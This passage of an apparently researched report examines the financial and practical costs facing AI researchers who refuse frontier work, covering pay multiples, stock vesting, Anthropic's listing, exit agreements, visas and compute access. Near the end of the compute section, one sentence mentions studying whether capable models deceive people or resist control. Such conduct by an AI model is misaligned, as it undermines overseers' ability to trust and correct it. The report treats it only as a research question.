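Mann thought even these offers were cheap compared with the value the companies create. 宁明亮Seerning (2026) describes headhunters' reasoning in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*. Training a frontier model can cost more than $100 million, and a very good researcher may save tens of millions in compute by improving the training method. Employers therefore bid according to what they would lose if a rival hired that person. Ability gets a researcher into the bidding, but the extra money goes to whichever skill is scarcest at the time, and it could disappear when a different skill becomes scarcest or the companies run short of cash.

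If that is right, pay is probably at a temporary peak for someone deciding in 2026 whether to refuse. The peak could make refusing harder than steady high pay would, because people have a reason to take the money now if it may not last.

Chinese employers are bidding in much the same way, though the evidence is weaker. 宁明亮Seerning quotes a headhunter who put annual pay for new PhDs from leading universities at 2 to 3 million yuan for ordinary candidates, 5 to 6 million for preferred ones and 8 to 9 million for the best. That is about $290,000 to $1.3 million at seven yuan to the dollar. The retailer JD.com reportedly offered one graduate 8 million yuan, and the American chip maker Nvidia reportedly offered a Peking University PhD about 2.9 million for the first year. None of the companies has confirmed these figures.

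### Company pay as a multiple of university pay

The ratios are based on twelve-month equivalents of university pay. The figures for a new graduate are the medians for people universities hired in 2025, and the figure for a star is the 90th percentile for full professors.

| Researcher | University, per year | Company, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New PhD, against a postdoctoral post | $84,000 | $400,000 to $1.3 million | 5 to 15 |
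| New PhD, against an assistant professorship | $171,000 | $400,000 to $1.3 million | 2 to 8 |
| Mid-career, against an associate professorship | $199,000 | $1.3 million to $3.1 million | 6.5 to 16 |
| Star, against a full professorship | $364,000 | $10 million to $75 million | 27 to 206 |

The new graduate's row is the least certain. Its lower figure is close to the Nvidia offer and the top of the headhunter's ordinary range, but both of those are Chinese figures, while the university pay is American. Its upper figure is Anthropic's average for all staff, which many new graduates won't reach. The mid-career row runs from Anthropic's average to the average at OpenAI's London office, so a researcher with a typical package could fall below it. For the star, $10 million is what OpenAI's best-paid researchers reportedly earn in a year, and $75 million is one year's share of Meta's largest four-year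 packages.

Without stock, the mid-career ratio falls to between two and five, which is still far more than the raw 28% gap that *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* found. Adjusting for differences between the researchers, as that paper did, would lower the AI ratios, since companies hire people whom universities would also pay well. The drop would be small, because university salaries don't go high enough to close much of the gap.

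The difference in dollars matters more than the ratio to someone deciding whether to leave. A researcher on Anthropic's average pay who became an associate professor would give up about $1.1 million a year. Roughly $260,000 of that would be salary and other cash, close to the $300,000 in the invented example of a researcher who stays despite her doubts. The other $830,000 would be stock, about twice the equity in that example.

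## How do stock and contract terms make it costly to leave?

Anthropic records an average of about $830,000 a year in stock per employee. A person who resigns can lose far more than that or almost nothing, depending on how much of the stock they already own, what a share is worth that day, and what they have agreed to in writing.

### From the offer letter to the first sale

An employee meets the terms in roughly this order:

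1. The offer letter promises stock options, restricted stock units or both. Options pay off only if the share price rises above the fixed price at which the employee may buy. In an example from SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation*, an option to buy at $10 gives its holder a $40 gain when the share is worth $50. Restricted stock units cost the employee nothing, so they keep some value even if the price falls.
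2. The award vests, which means that it becomes the employee's own bit by bit, at many technology companies over four years. Someone who leaves generally keeps the vested part and forfeits the rest.
3. Often nothing vests until a minimum period of service has passed. This is the cliff, and it usually lasts a year.
4. A person with vested options can exercise them, which means paying the fixed price and receiving the shares. Tax may fall due at this point, even if there is nowhere to sell the shares.
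5. While the company is private, the main chance to sell is a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff sell shares to investors or back to the company.
6. If the company lists on a stock exchange, a lock-up stops insiders from selling for some months.

Leaving a private company can be expensive even for someone whose options have vested. Many companies give only about three months to exercise options to departing employees, who have to quickly find the money for the purchase price and perhaps the tax.

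Tender offers ease this problem, though companies decide who may take part and how much they may sell. In Anthropic's first buyback, in May 2025, current and former staff with at least two years' service could sell up to 20% of their shares, with a cap of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In April 2026 Anthropic completed a much larger offer, paying about $4.66 billion for 180 million shares at $25.91 each, IBTimes UK reports. At the listing price seven months later, those shares would have fetched $14.9 billion, so selling early cost the sellers about $10 billion.

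*AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) cites an estimate from The Information that early employees and investors at the two companies sold about $14 billion of shares in five years. More than $9 billion of that went to OpenAI's staff in at least eight sales. They still depend on such sales, because Altman has said the company won't go public in 2026.

### Six months at Anthropic, none at OpenAI

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, before any of his equity had vested. According to Coxon, cited by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, staff must stay six months before any of their stock vests.

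OpenAI used to make new employees wait the usual twelve months before any of their stock vested. It cut this waiting period, known as a cliff, to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was dropping it altogether (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*). Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly made a similar change that summer. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that the aim was to encourage new employees to take risks, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). With a cliff, a recruit whose ambitious project fails may lose the job before owning any stock.

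A cliff can give a researcher with doubts a financial reason to delay leaving. Suppose a hypothetical recruit's stock is worth $4.8 million over four years, or $100,000 a month, and she wants to leave after five months. Without a cliff, she takes $500,000 with her. With a six-month cliff, she gets nothing if she leaves then, but $600,000 if she stays one more month. That month is worth six times as much to her as it would be without the cliff.

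The first few months are also when a new employee learns what the work is really like, so a cliff penalises people who change their minds quickly. It also penalises refusing a task, since someone fired for it in the fifth month loses the same $500,000. OpenAI presumably didn't make its change for conscientious objectors, but it also reduces how much money they lose by refusing early.

The change also makes joining less risky, because a researcher who is unsure about OpenAI can now leave after three months with some stock. This probably brings in a few people who would otherwise have stayed away. Whether a campaigner should welcome this depends on how many of them then leave, and nobody has published figures. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, thinks start-ups in general are unlikely to follow.

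### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*, they opened at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17.

Press reports of Anthropic's value that week range from $1.35 trillion to $2.1 trillion. Nearly all of the difference comes from the share price, as this table shows. The last column is the valuation divided by the share price.

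| Valuation | Share price | Implied number of shares |
|---|---|---|
| $1.35 trillion | $74, the middle of the first price range | 18.2 billion |
| $1.4 trillion | $78, the top of that range | 17.9 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | $83, the listing price | 18.1 billion |
| $1.75 trillion | $97.17, the first day's close | 18.0 billion |

So each figure is based on about 18 billion shares. This is the fully diluted count, which includes staff options and restricted stock units as if they were already shares. The economics blog Noahpinion values the company, after a further fall the next day, at $1.175 trillion in one place and about 80% of $2 trillion in another. The lower number is either a mistake or based on a narrower share count, and the higher one implies a share price of about $89.

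According to the prospectus, holders of Anthropic options had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September and could buy shares at an average price of $2.91. About $73 billion of the gains had vested, according to the Reuters report on VCCircle. If all the option holders had resigned that day, they would have forfeited the other $46 billion.

These figures don't use the $83 price. IBTimes UK explains that for the same table three months earlier, Anthropic used its own estimate of the shares' value at the time, so the gains at listing were probably larger. At the end of June the total was $98.2 billion, of which $50.1 billion had vested. The vested part then grew from 51% to 61% in one quarter.

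Staff appear to have earned a much smaller share of their restricted stock units than of their options. If Anthropic had listed on 30 June, it would have booked $2.9 billion for service staff had already given towards their units, with most of the $23.7 billion expense still to come. By that measure, they had earned only 11% or 12% of their units. Someone who holds mostly options has probably been at Anthropic for years and could leave with much of their stock, while someone who holds mostly units probably could not.

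The lock-up is looser than usual. Non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and can sell up to another 35% after Anthropic publishes its annual results for 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* cites the prospectus for a first-day maximum of 316 million shares, worth $26 billion at $83 each. Most of the remaining restrictions on staff seem to end by the 180th day after the prospectus, around mid-May 2027. The seven founders have to wait up to a year, though they can sell 29% after about six months.

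Resigning doesn't delay anyone's sales, because the lock-up covers former employees as well as current ones. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that after the first two selling opportunities most employees will have to use preset trading plans, which fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. (Mint ties the second opportunity to the first quarterly results, but it is very likely the same event as the annual results.) Many employees will have to wait 60 days before the first sale under these plans, twice the legal minimum. If the trading-plan rule applies only to current staff, as Mint's description suggests, people who quit could sell more freely than those who stay.

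### How rich did the staff become?

The prospectus doesn't show what any ordinary employee holds, so two firms have built models to estimate it. Hill runs a marketplace for private companies' shares, and Sacra researches private companies. Reuters could not verify either firm's estimates.

| | Hill | Sacra |
|---|---|---|
| People counted | Employees other than founders | Current and former employees |
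| Stock counted | All of it, apparently including unvested stock | Vested stock only, before tax |
| Share price | Not stated, probably $83 | $74 |
| Over $100 million | 598 | No estimate |
| Over $10 million | Up to 2,800 | No estimate |
| Over $1 million | About 5,100 | About 2,800 |

Hill and Sacra both give the figure 2,800, but Hill uses it for people with more than $10 million and Sacra for people with at least $1 million.

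Price can't explain much of the gap, because $83 is only 12% more than $74. The main reason is almost certainly vesting. Noahpinion quotes a breakdown by Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, for a valuation of $2 trillion, or about $111 a share:

| Year of hiring | People | Stock per person | The same at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 or earlier | 300 to 500 | $110 million to $400 million | $82 million to $300 million |
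| 2024 | 440 to 640 | $200 million to $300 million | $150 million to $225 million |
| 2025 | 1,360 | $70 million to $95 million | $52 million to $71 million |
| 2026 | 3,000 | $10 million to $20 million | $7.5 million to $15 million |

More than half the staff arrived in 2026, and little of their stock had vested by November. Hill counts them as millionaires, but Sacra mostly doesn't, because it counts only stock that a person could keep after leaving. That makes Sacra's method more useful to someone deciding whether to leave.

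Benson's breakdown probably also overstates what some people hold. His first two groups add up to 940, exactly Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2024, so he seems to assume none of those people has since left. The pool he divides also covers all employee options and restricted stock units, some of which presumably belong to former employees.

How much employees gain from their stock seems to depend more on when they joined than on what job they did. A 2024 advertisement for an administrative post with a salary of $140,000 to $190,000 described equity as a major part of the pay. Benson told Reuters that junior staff who joined early should do better than senior people who joined just before the stock market listing.

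### What leaving halfway costs

Weinberg, in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, cites a New York Times estimate that options on $1 million of stock awarded in 2024 had become worth about $66 million on average, but he doesn't give the share price behind it. Options from that year let holders buy shares at an average of $1.30, so $1 million of stock means about 769,000 options. At $83 a share, the stock would be worth $63.8 million, or $62.8 million after subtracting the purchase price, which is close to the estimate.

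Assume that the award vests evenly over four years. This is the common pattern at technology companies, and Anthropic's own schedule may differ. A researcher who received her award in November 2024 would have been exactly halfway through when the shares began trading. If she had resigned then, she would have kept half the options and forfeited the other half:

| Share price | Gain on the whole award | Gain forfeited at two years |
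|---|---|---|
| Not stated (New York Times estimate) | $66 million | $33 million |
| $83, the listing price | $62.8 million | $31.4 million |
| $25.91, the April tender offer | $18.9 million | $9.5 million |
| $1.30, the price when awarded | $0 | $0 |

At the listing price, she would forfeit the equivalent of about 158 years of an associate professor's pay, or 48 years at April's price. If she stayed, she would earn another $1.3 million a month before tax. Each $10 fall in the share price would reduce her loss from leaving by about $3.8 million.

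A colleague who joined two years after her was awarded $1 million of restricted stock units at $83 a share. If he leaves halfway through vesting and the price hasn't changed, he forfeits $500,000. Both grants were worth the same when awarded, but leaving costs her over sixty times as much because she joined earlier. She would also leave with $31.4 million and he with $500,000, so it isn't obvious which of them would find it harder to go.

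The calculation leaves out tax, which could take a third or more of the gain. It also leaves out later awards. Companies often give staff new stock each year, so the unvested amount may never fall to zero.

### Exit agreements

Vesting affects stock that people haven't earned yet. Until 2024 OpenAI's exit papers also threatened stock that they had.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose all their vested equity. Documents that Piper published soon afterwards also gave the company wide power to keep former staff out of tender offers, which at a private company could leave them with shares they had no way to sell.

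Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, although Piper found his signature on company documents that gave OpenAI similar powers. OpenAI then told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual.

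If the researcher in the worked example had been subject to terms like these, she would have forfeited $31.4 million by leaving, then had to choose between staying silent and losing the other $31.4 million. Somebody who only wanted to stop doing the work could agree to stay silent and lose nothing more, so the terms raised the cost of speaking out much more than the cost of refusing. But a person who leaves without explanation does little to discourage the next recruit. The threat may have worked without OpenAI ever canceling anyone's equity, since there would be no record of the people who stayed silent because of it.

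### Notice, non-compete clauses and visas

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids non-compete clauses in nearly all employment contracts, so a researcher in San Francisco can resign and join a rival almost at once. Companies there have few other legal means of keeping people, which is probably one reason they rely heavily on unvested stock.

In Britain, by contrast, employers can enforce a non-compete clause if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect their business. Senior staff also often have notice periods of several months, during which an employer may put them on garden leave, where they receive full pay but do no work. In 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind had barred some of its British staff from joining competitors for up to a year, with pay in some cases.

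Non-compete clauses and garden leave deter conscientious refusal less than they seem to. A non-compete clause normally covers competitors, and a researcher who thinks nobody should build superintelligence probably isn't planning to join one. If she goes to a university, the clause may not apply, and on garden leave she would be paid for months without having to do the work she objects to. The clause is a bigger obstacle for someone who wants to move to an AI company with stricter safeguards. A year away from the field is also a real loss when methods change this quickly.

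Work visas can matter more than stock or contract terms. In the United States, the common H-1B visa depends on a sponsoring employer, and a holder who resigns normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Universities are exempt from the annual limit on these visas, so moving to a professorship is fairly straightforward for someone with an offer. Moving to independent writing or campaigning is usually harder because there is no sponsor. Anyone who leaves partway through an employer-sponsored application for permanent residence may also have to repeat some of it. Britain's Skilled Worker visa creates a similar dependence on an employer. These researchers can therefore risk their right to stay in the country by refusing, and money from vested stock can't directly buy that right.

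### Does the stock hold people or free them?

Unvested stock can keep researchers from leaving because few people would walk away from $1.3 million a month, and a researcher who plans to leave can always decide to wait for the next vesting date. A rival AI company can pay for the forfeited stock, as Meta did in 2025, but a university can't. Unvested stock is therefore a stronger barrier to leaving the industry than to changing employers within it, which is the opposite of what a campaign against the work needs.

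The opposite argument rests on the $73 billion that had already vested. The researcher in the example could have resigned on the day of the listing and, if the 10% limit applies to vested options, sold about $3.1 million of stock the same day. The next 35% would bring in another $11 million early in 2027 if the price held. After that she could take a university salary, or none, and live comfortably.

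Wealth also changes how much money she would give up to avoid work that makes her uncomfortable. The first invented researcher valued avoiding this discomfort at $150,000 a year. Someone with $30 million in the bank might give up several million to avoid the same discomfort, because she would hardly notice the money. Her unvested stock is still worth $31.4 million on paper, but it may be worth much less to her.

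Companies seem to believe that letting employees sell some of their stock helps to keep them. Wilson describes tender offers as a way to ease the frustration of staff who are rich on paper but can't sell, and advises employers to allow enough selling to keep people content without removing their reason to stay. The limits on Anthropic's first buyback fit that advice. An employee who sold $2 million of shares could buy a house and still keep at least 80% of their holding. The listing allows much more selling, and Anthropic will soon have little control over how much its longest-serving employees can sell.

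Vested stock may affect what researchers say after they leave. A former employee with $20 million of Anthropic shares loses money if public criticism pushes the price down, which is a reason to be cautious even without an agreement. Coxon referred to this incentive when he told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", although he still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

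If both arguments are right, staff who joined by 2024 are the most able to refuse, and those who joined in the last year or two are under the most financial pressure to stay. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, presumably once their stock had vested. These few cases fit, but departures after the listing will be a better test. Marcelo Ballve, Sacra's head of research, expects Anthropic to reserve large joining awards for the most sought-after recruits from now on. If he is right, ordinary engineers will have less unvested stock to lose, and the specialists who are hardest to replace will have the most.

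## How much computing power can a researcher get outside the large companies?

A researcher outside the large companies can usually get a handful of chips for a few days at a time. That is enough for a great deal of AI research, but far too little to train anything like the models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google sell. Hardly anyone who leaves one of these companies can afford to replace the computing power they had there, even with vested stock that could cover their lost salary for years.

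Most of the chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which do many calculations at once. Researchers measure a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

### Which research needs a lot of compute

Some questions can't even be asked until somebody has spent the compute:

- Pre-training is the long first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. To test a new pre-training method, a researcher has to train one model with it and one without. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so the test has to be large too.
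- A scaling study measures how performance changes as models get more compute. Researchers train a series of models, each several times more expensive than the last. If each costs ten times the one before, the largest takes about 90% of the budget.
- In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes its more successful attempts more likely. Doing this at large scale takes an enormous number of attempts, and long tasks make each one expensive.

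Other research needs no model or starts from one that is already trained. Theory may need almost no compute. Evaluation, which means testing what a model can do, needs only enough compute to run the model.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained model, so they need its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can download the parameters of open-weight models. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, so it fits on one 80-gigabyte chip. A model with a trillion parameters would need 25 such chips just to hold it, although storing each number less precisely reduces this. Interpretability research therefore needs little computing power for small and medium models but much more for the largest ones.

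### What a university researcher gets

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. They could typically use four GPUs for days at a time. The better-equipped could use four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. About 85% had no budget for renting compute from cloud companies, so they depended on their university's machines. One described waiting two or three days for a turn, and 41% said their cluster couldn't combine several machines for a single job.

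A machine with eight A100s, Nvidia's main data-centre chip before the H100, cost less than $200,000 to buy but about $650,000 to rent from Amazon with a five-year reservation.

The survey was small, and the researchers recruited people through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so those with complaints may have been more likely to respond. But the figure of four GPUs also appears in a much larger study of published work.

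In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), Hao, Huang and colleagues ran a keyword search on 34,828 papers accepted at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. They found 5,889 about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other people adapt. They used a language model to extract the hardware details, but only about one paper in six gave a number of GPUs, so they also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers.

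The median paper used four GPUs, while the mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. Papers on pre-training, 13% of the total, were the only type that used significantly more GPUs than the rest. Four is probably too low for a whole project, though. Hao and colleagues were able to compare some papers with their authors' own accounts, and 46% of those authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated, often for experiments they left out.

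Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long four chips would take to reproduce Pythia, a family of small language models built for research:

| Parameters | Four A100s | Four H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3 days | 2 days |
| 1 billion | 18 days | 8 days |
| 2.8 billion | 71 days | 31 days |
| 6.9 billion | 170 days | 69 days |

These times are for well-tuned software. Only 10% of the academics surveyed had access to H100s, and only 17% were pre-training models, all with fewer than a billion parameters. Most used their GPUs to run existing models, adapt them or train small ones.

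University hardware has improved, but much more slowly than the companies'. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, studied 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Among papers that reported enough detail, the speed of the median set-up rose about fourteenfold between 2020 and 2025, to roughly that of four A100s. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks compute, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year, which would be about 3,000-fold over the same five years. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is a speed and the second a total, and because some of the papers behind the median came from companies.

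### What the companies have

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies built 87 of them, universities and companies built five together, and a university built one alone. Allen and Taufer's *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's list had none from universities in 2024. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, using criteria such as whether they advance the state of the art, so the count leaves out many small university models.

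xAI's training run for Grok 4 is the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Frontier AI companies now publish so little about training that there may well have been larger runs.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts. The whole city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Musk's Colossus 2 is second at 946, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, is third at 824. Epoch AI estimates that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record was the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and, if the trend has held, well over a million by November 2026.

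Sites this large also let companies run more experiments. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site in December 2025 could repeat the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, more than 20 times a month.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Universities still can't afford much of the rest. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Allen and Taufer report that a US computing department at the 90th percentile spent $45.5 million on all its research in a year, about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every ten hours that quarter.

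Anthropic's spending on compute comes to about $7.5 million per year for each of its 5,300 staff, nearly six times their average pay. Much of that compute runs Claude for customers, and the rest isn't divided equally among researchers. Even so, a researcher who moves to a university may well lose access to compute worth more than the pay she gives up.

### Ten thousand years on four chips

A former xAI engineer who tried to repeat the Grok 4 run on four H100s would have better equipment than most of the surveyed academics had.

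1. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision, the figure in Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*. Assume the training uses 16-bit numbers, which halve the speed to about 990 trillion, or 9.9 × 10^14.
2. Four of them can do 3.96 × 10^15 a second.
3. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they manage 40% of their top speed, the four do 1.58 × 10^15 a second.
4. Dividing 5 × 10^26 by 1.58 × 10^15 gives 3.16 × 10^11 seconds.
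5. A year has 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so the run takes about 10,000 years.

The 40% is an assumption. Khandelwal and colleagues found that untuned training ran about six times slower than the chips' specifications implied, and that tuning made it 4.3 times faster on average. At those speeds, roughly 17% and 70% of the chips' top speed, the run would take about 24,000 years untuned or 5,600 years tuned.

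In practice, four H100s couldn't start training Grok 4, because the model wouldn't fit in their memory. Stanford HAI describes a 32-billion-parameter model as nearly 90 times smaller than Grok 4, which implies that Grok 4 has almost 3 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, those would fill nearly 6,000 gigabytes, and four H100s have 320 gigabytes of memory.

Finishing the run in 100 days would take about 146,000 H100s. Khandelwal and colleagues give a price of $130,000 for a machine with four, so the chips would cost around $4.7 billion. The hypothetical Anthropic researcher who could leave with $31.4 million of vested stock could buy about 970 chips if she spent all of it and paid no tax, and the run would take her 41 years. But 970 H100s are far more than almost any university would give one person. A few of the richest researchers who leave could set up small laboratories with better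 equipment than their former professors have.

### Does the shortage hold researchers back?

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) made an early argument that unequal access to computing power affects who can do AI research. It used 171,394 papers from 57 computer science venues, according to AcaWiki, a site that summarises research. Ahmed and Wahed took the 2012 ImageNet contest, which an image-recognition program trained on GPUs won easily, as the moment when compute began to matter, and compared AI conferences with other computer science conferences before and after it. Large companies and elite universities gained ground in AI, while less prestigious universities lost it.

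According to *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reported in 2024 that purely academic teams had become rarer at the leading venues, and that academics had turned towards testing and building on models that companies had released. Limited access to computing power is one explanation for both trends. Another is that companies hired many of the academics.

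Both papers describe a period that has passed, and AI agents that do research could make the problem worse. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that agents produce more results when they get more compute. Of two equally able researchers, the one with the larger compute budget would then produce more work, and hiring and promotion committees would credit the difference to the researchers themselves. This is a prediction, and nobody has measured the effect. If it comes true, researchers who refuse would have weaker reputations as well as fewer experiments.

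*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of more than 500 AI researchers in the United States. Asked about their most significant project, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, and 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half said they would hire people first, and about a fifth said they would buy compute first. Academics reported using about as many GPU-hours as people in industry, though possibly on cheaper chips.

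Still, 76% of them had at least sometimes revised a project for lack of compute. The survey dates from mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and most of the roughly 31,000 people on the contact lists didn't answer.

Computing power is also only weakly linked to citations. In the papers that Chen and colleagues studied from 2020 to 2023, the fifth with the most powerful hardware had 84% to 90% of the GPU capability but only 27% to 32% of the citations. Ten times as much capability was associated with a rise of about 3.5 percentile points in citation rank. Among papers in the top fifth for hardware, 14.5% were highly cited, compared with 9.1% of the others. Hao and colleagues likewise found that accepted and rejected papers at one conference had used very similar amounts of compute. They still conclude that more compute makes publication in top venues more likely, though their comparison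 barely supports this.

Citation studies count only published papers, so they miss the pre-training experiments that academics abandon for lack of GPUs and the company experiments that stay secret. There is good evidence that people can have successful careers with four GPUs, but that doesn't mean they can do the research they would have chosen.

A researcher who can't train a strong model can download an open-weight one. Stanford HAI compares Grok 4 with OLMo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. OLMo did about as well on several benchmarks and came out roughly five months later. Grok 4 may be well ahead on tasks the benchmarks don't cover, but the best open models still seem to trail the best closed ones by months.

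Most scientists use AI models well behind the frontier. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly three-quarters of the models scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters. The typical model was at least three years old when the paper using it appeared. Cost is one likely reason, but many scientists probably don't need anything larger.

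People disagree about this largely because they have different researchers in mind. Gelles and colleagues found that people who already used a lot of compute were the exception, and worried more about getting enough of it. Someone who has spent three years pre-training models at OpenAI is in that group, so a survey of all AI researchers will understate what she would lose by leaving.

### What a person who leaves can still study

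With four to eight GPUs, a former employee can do theory, test models, adapt open-weight ones and study their internals. She can also pre-train models of a few billion parameters, though this takes a month or two. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, writes that small groups can also study more efficient methods, but thinks they may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about frontier systems.

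A researcher outside the large companies would have to give up pre-training and reinforcement learning at the largest scale, and any scaling study that reaches the frontier. She also couldn't see models before their release or learn how the company trained them. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 came out without their training code. The most common form of access was the company's own interface, which lets an outsider send questions to the model but not look inside it. Marciniak points out that a provider's terms can restrict research or let the provider suspend an account, so a critic of Anthropic who wants to test Claude needs Anthropic's permission to continue.

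Some companies give academics free cloud credits, but accepting them creates another kind of dependence on companies. Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that papers acknowledging such credits were less likely to use open-weight models. Public programmes such as the National AI Research Resource in the United States also provide computing power, but little compared with a company cluster.

How much a researcher loses by refusing depends on her reason. If she thinks nobody should build superintelligence, she wouldn't want to run most of the experiments she gives up, so the value of her lost research opportunity may be close to zero, well below the $100,000 a year in the first invented example. A pre-training specialist who left over one company's conduct would lose the use of her main skill unless she joined a rival.

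Independent researchers have the most trouble finding out whether the most capable models deceive people or resist control. They can test released models from outside and study open ones in detail. If this behaviour appears only in the newest models, or only during training, they have to work at a company or rely on what the company chooses to publish.

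## How many AI graduates and professors have moved to companies?

About two thirds of new AI PhD graduates in the United States and Canada now go into industry, up from half in 2010. Professors leave much less often, and the most careful count of their departures stops in 2018. These numbers matter for refusal because researchers probably care most about what their colleagues think, and a colleague who works for an AI company, or hopes to, is unlikely to look down on someone who joins one.

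### Where new doctoral graduates go

CRA's annual survey, the source of the university salaries above, also asks departments what their new doctoral graduates are doing. From the answers, Stanford HAI takes the graduates who specialised in AI:

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2016 | 134 | 63 | 4 | 67% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 70% |
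| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

Until 2021 academia took between 42 and 84 of these graduates a year, and nearly all the growth went to industry. Between 2022 and 2024 academia took 66 of the 80 extra graduates. Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the idea of a brain drain. But the figures for academia include postdoctoral posts, which last only a few years, so some of these people will probably join companies later.

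The turn towards academia looks brief in CRA's 2025 figures, which cover all new computing doctorates, of which AI is the largest specialty. Among 63 departments and schools that reported every year, industry's share of US graduates fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Academia's share fell from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025. Stanford HAI's series on AI graduates ends in 2024, so it can't show whether they also shifted back towards industry.

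The sources disagree for several reasons:

- Stanford HAI gives industry's share in 2024 as both 65% and 62.75%. The first figure is a share of the 442 people in the three sectors. The second also counts 17 who were self-employed, unemployed or doing something else.
- Departments lose track of people. In 2025 they didn't know what had become of 578 of 2,093 US graduates. If all of those had gone into industry, its share would be 72%, and if none had, 45%.
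- Not every department answers. According to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), about 73% of US institutions respond to CRA on average. The Survey of Earned Doctorates, which goes to the graduates themselves, gets answers from more than 90%.
- Definitions of AI vary enormously. Stanford HAI also counts about 6,000 US doctorates in 2024 in fields related to AI software, a category that includes computational and applied mathematics.

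Another commonly cited figure is that 70% of new AI doctoral graduates go into industry, up from about 20% two decades ago. Sternlicht (2025), in *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*, credits it to MIT and dates it to 2023. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) credits it to Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, who argued in Science in 2023 that companies increasingly dominate both the inputs and outputs of AI research. The two are very likely the same figure, and the data are probably a few years older than the Science article. The date makes little difference, since Stanford HAI counted 70% for 2020 and 72% for 2023.

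All these sources treat any private employer as industry, so a graduate who joins a bank counts the same as one who joins OpenAI. The published totals don't show how many go to frontier AI companies.

It is also normal for a large share of PhDs to work in industry. Karnes summarised a survey of more than 25,000 doctoral alumni for the Council of Graduate Schools and reports that only about a third of PhDs across all fields work in academia. Universities couldn't employ most of their doctoral graduates as professors anyway. The median computing programme awards about 0.45 doctorates a year for each tenure-track professor, which comes to 13 or 14 over a 30-year career, and the university needs only one of those graduates to replace the professor.

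### How many professors have left

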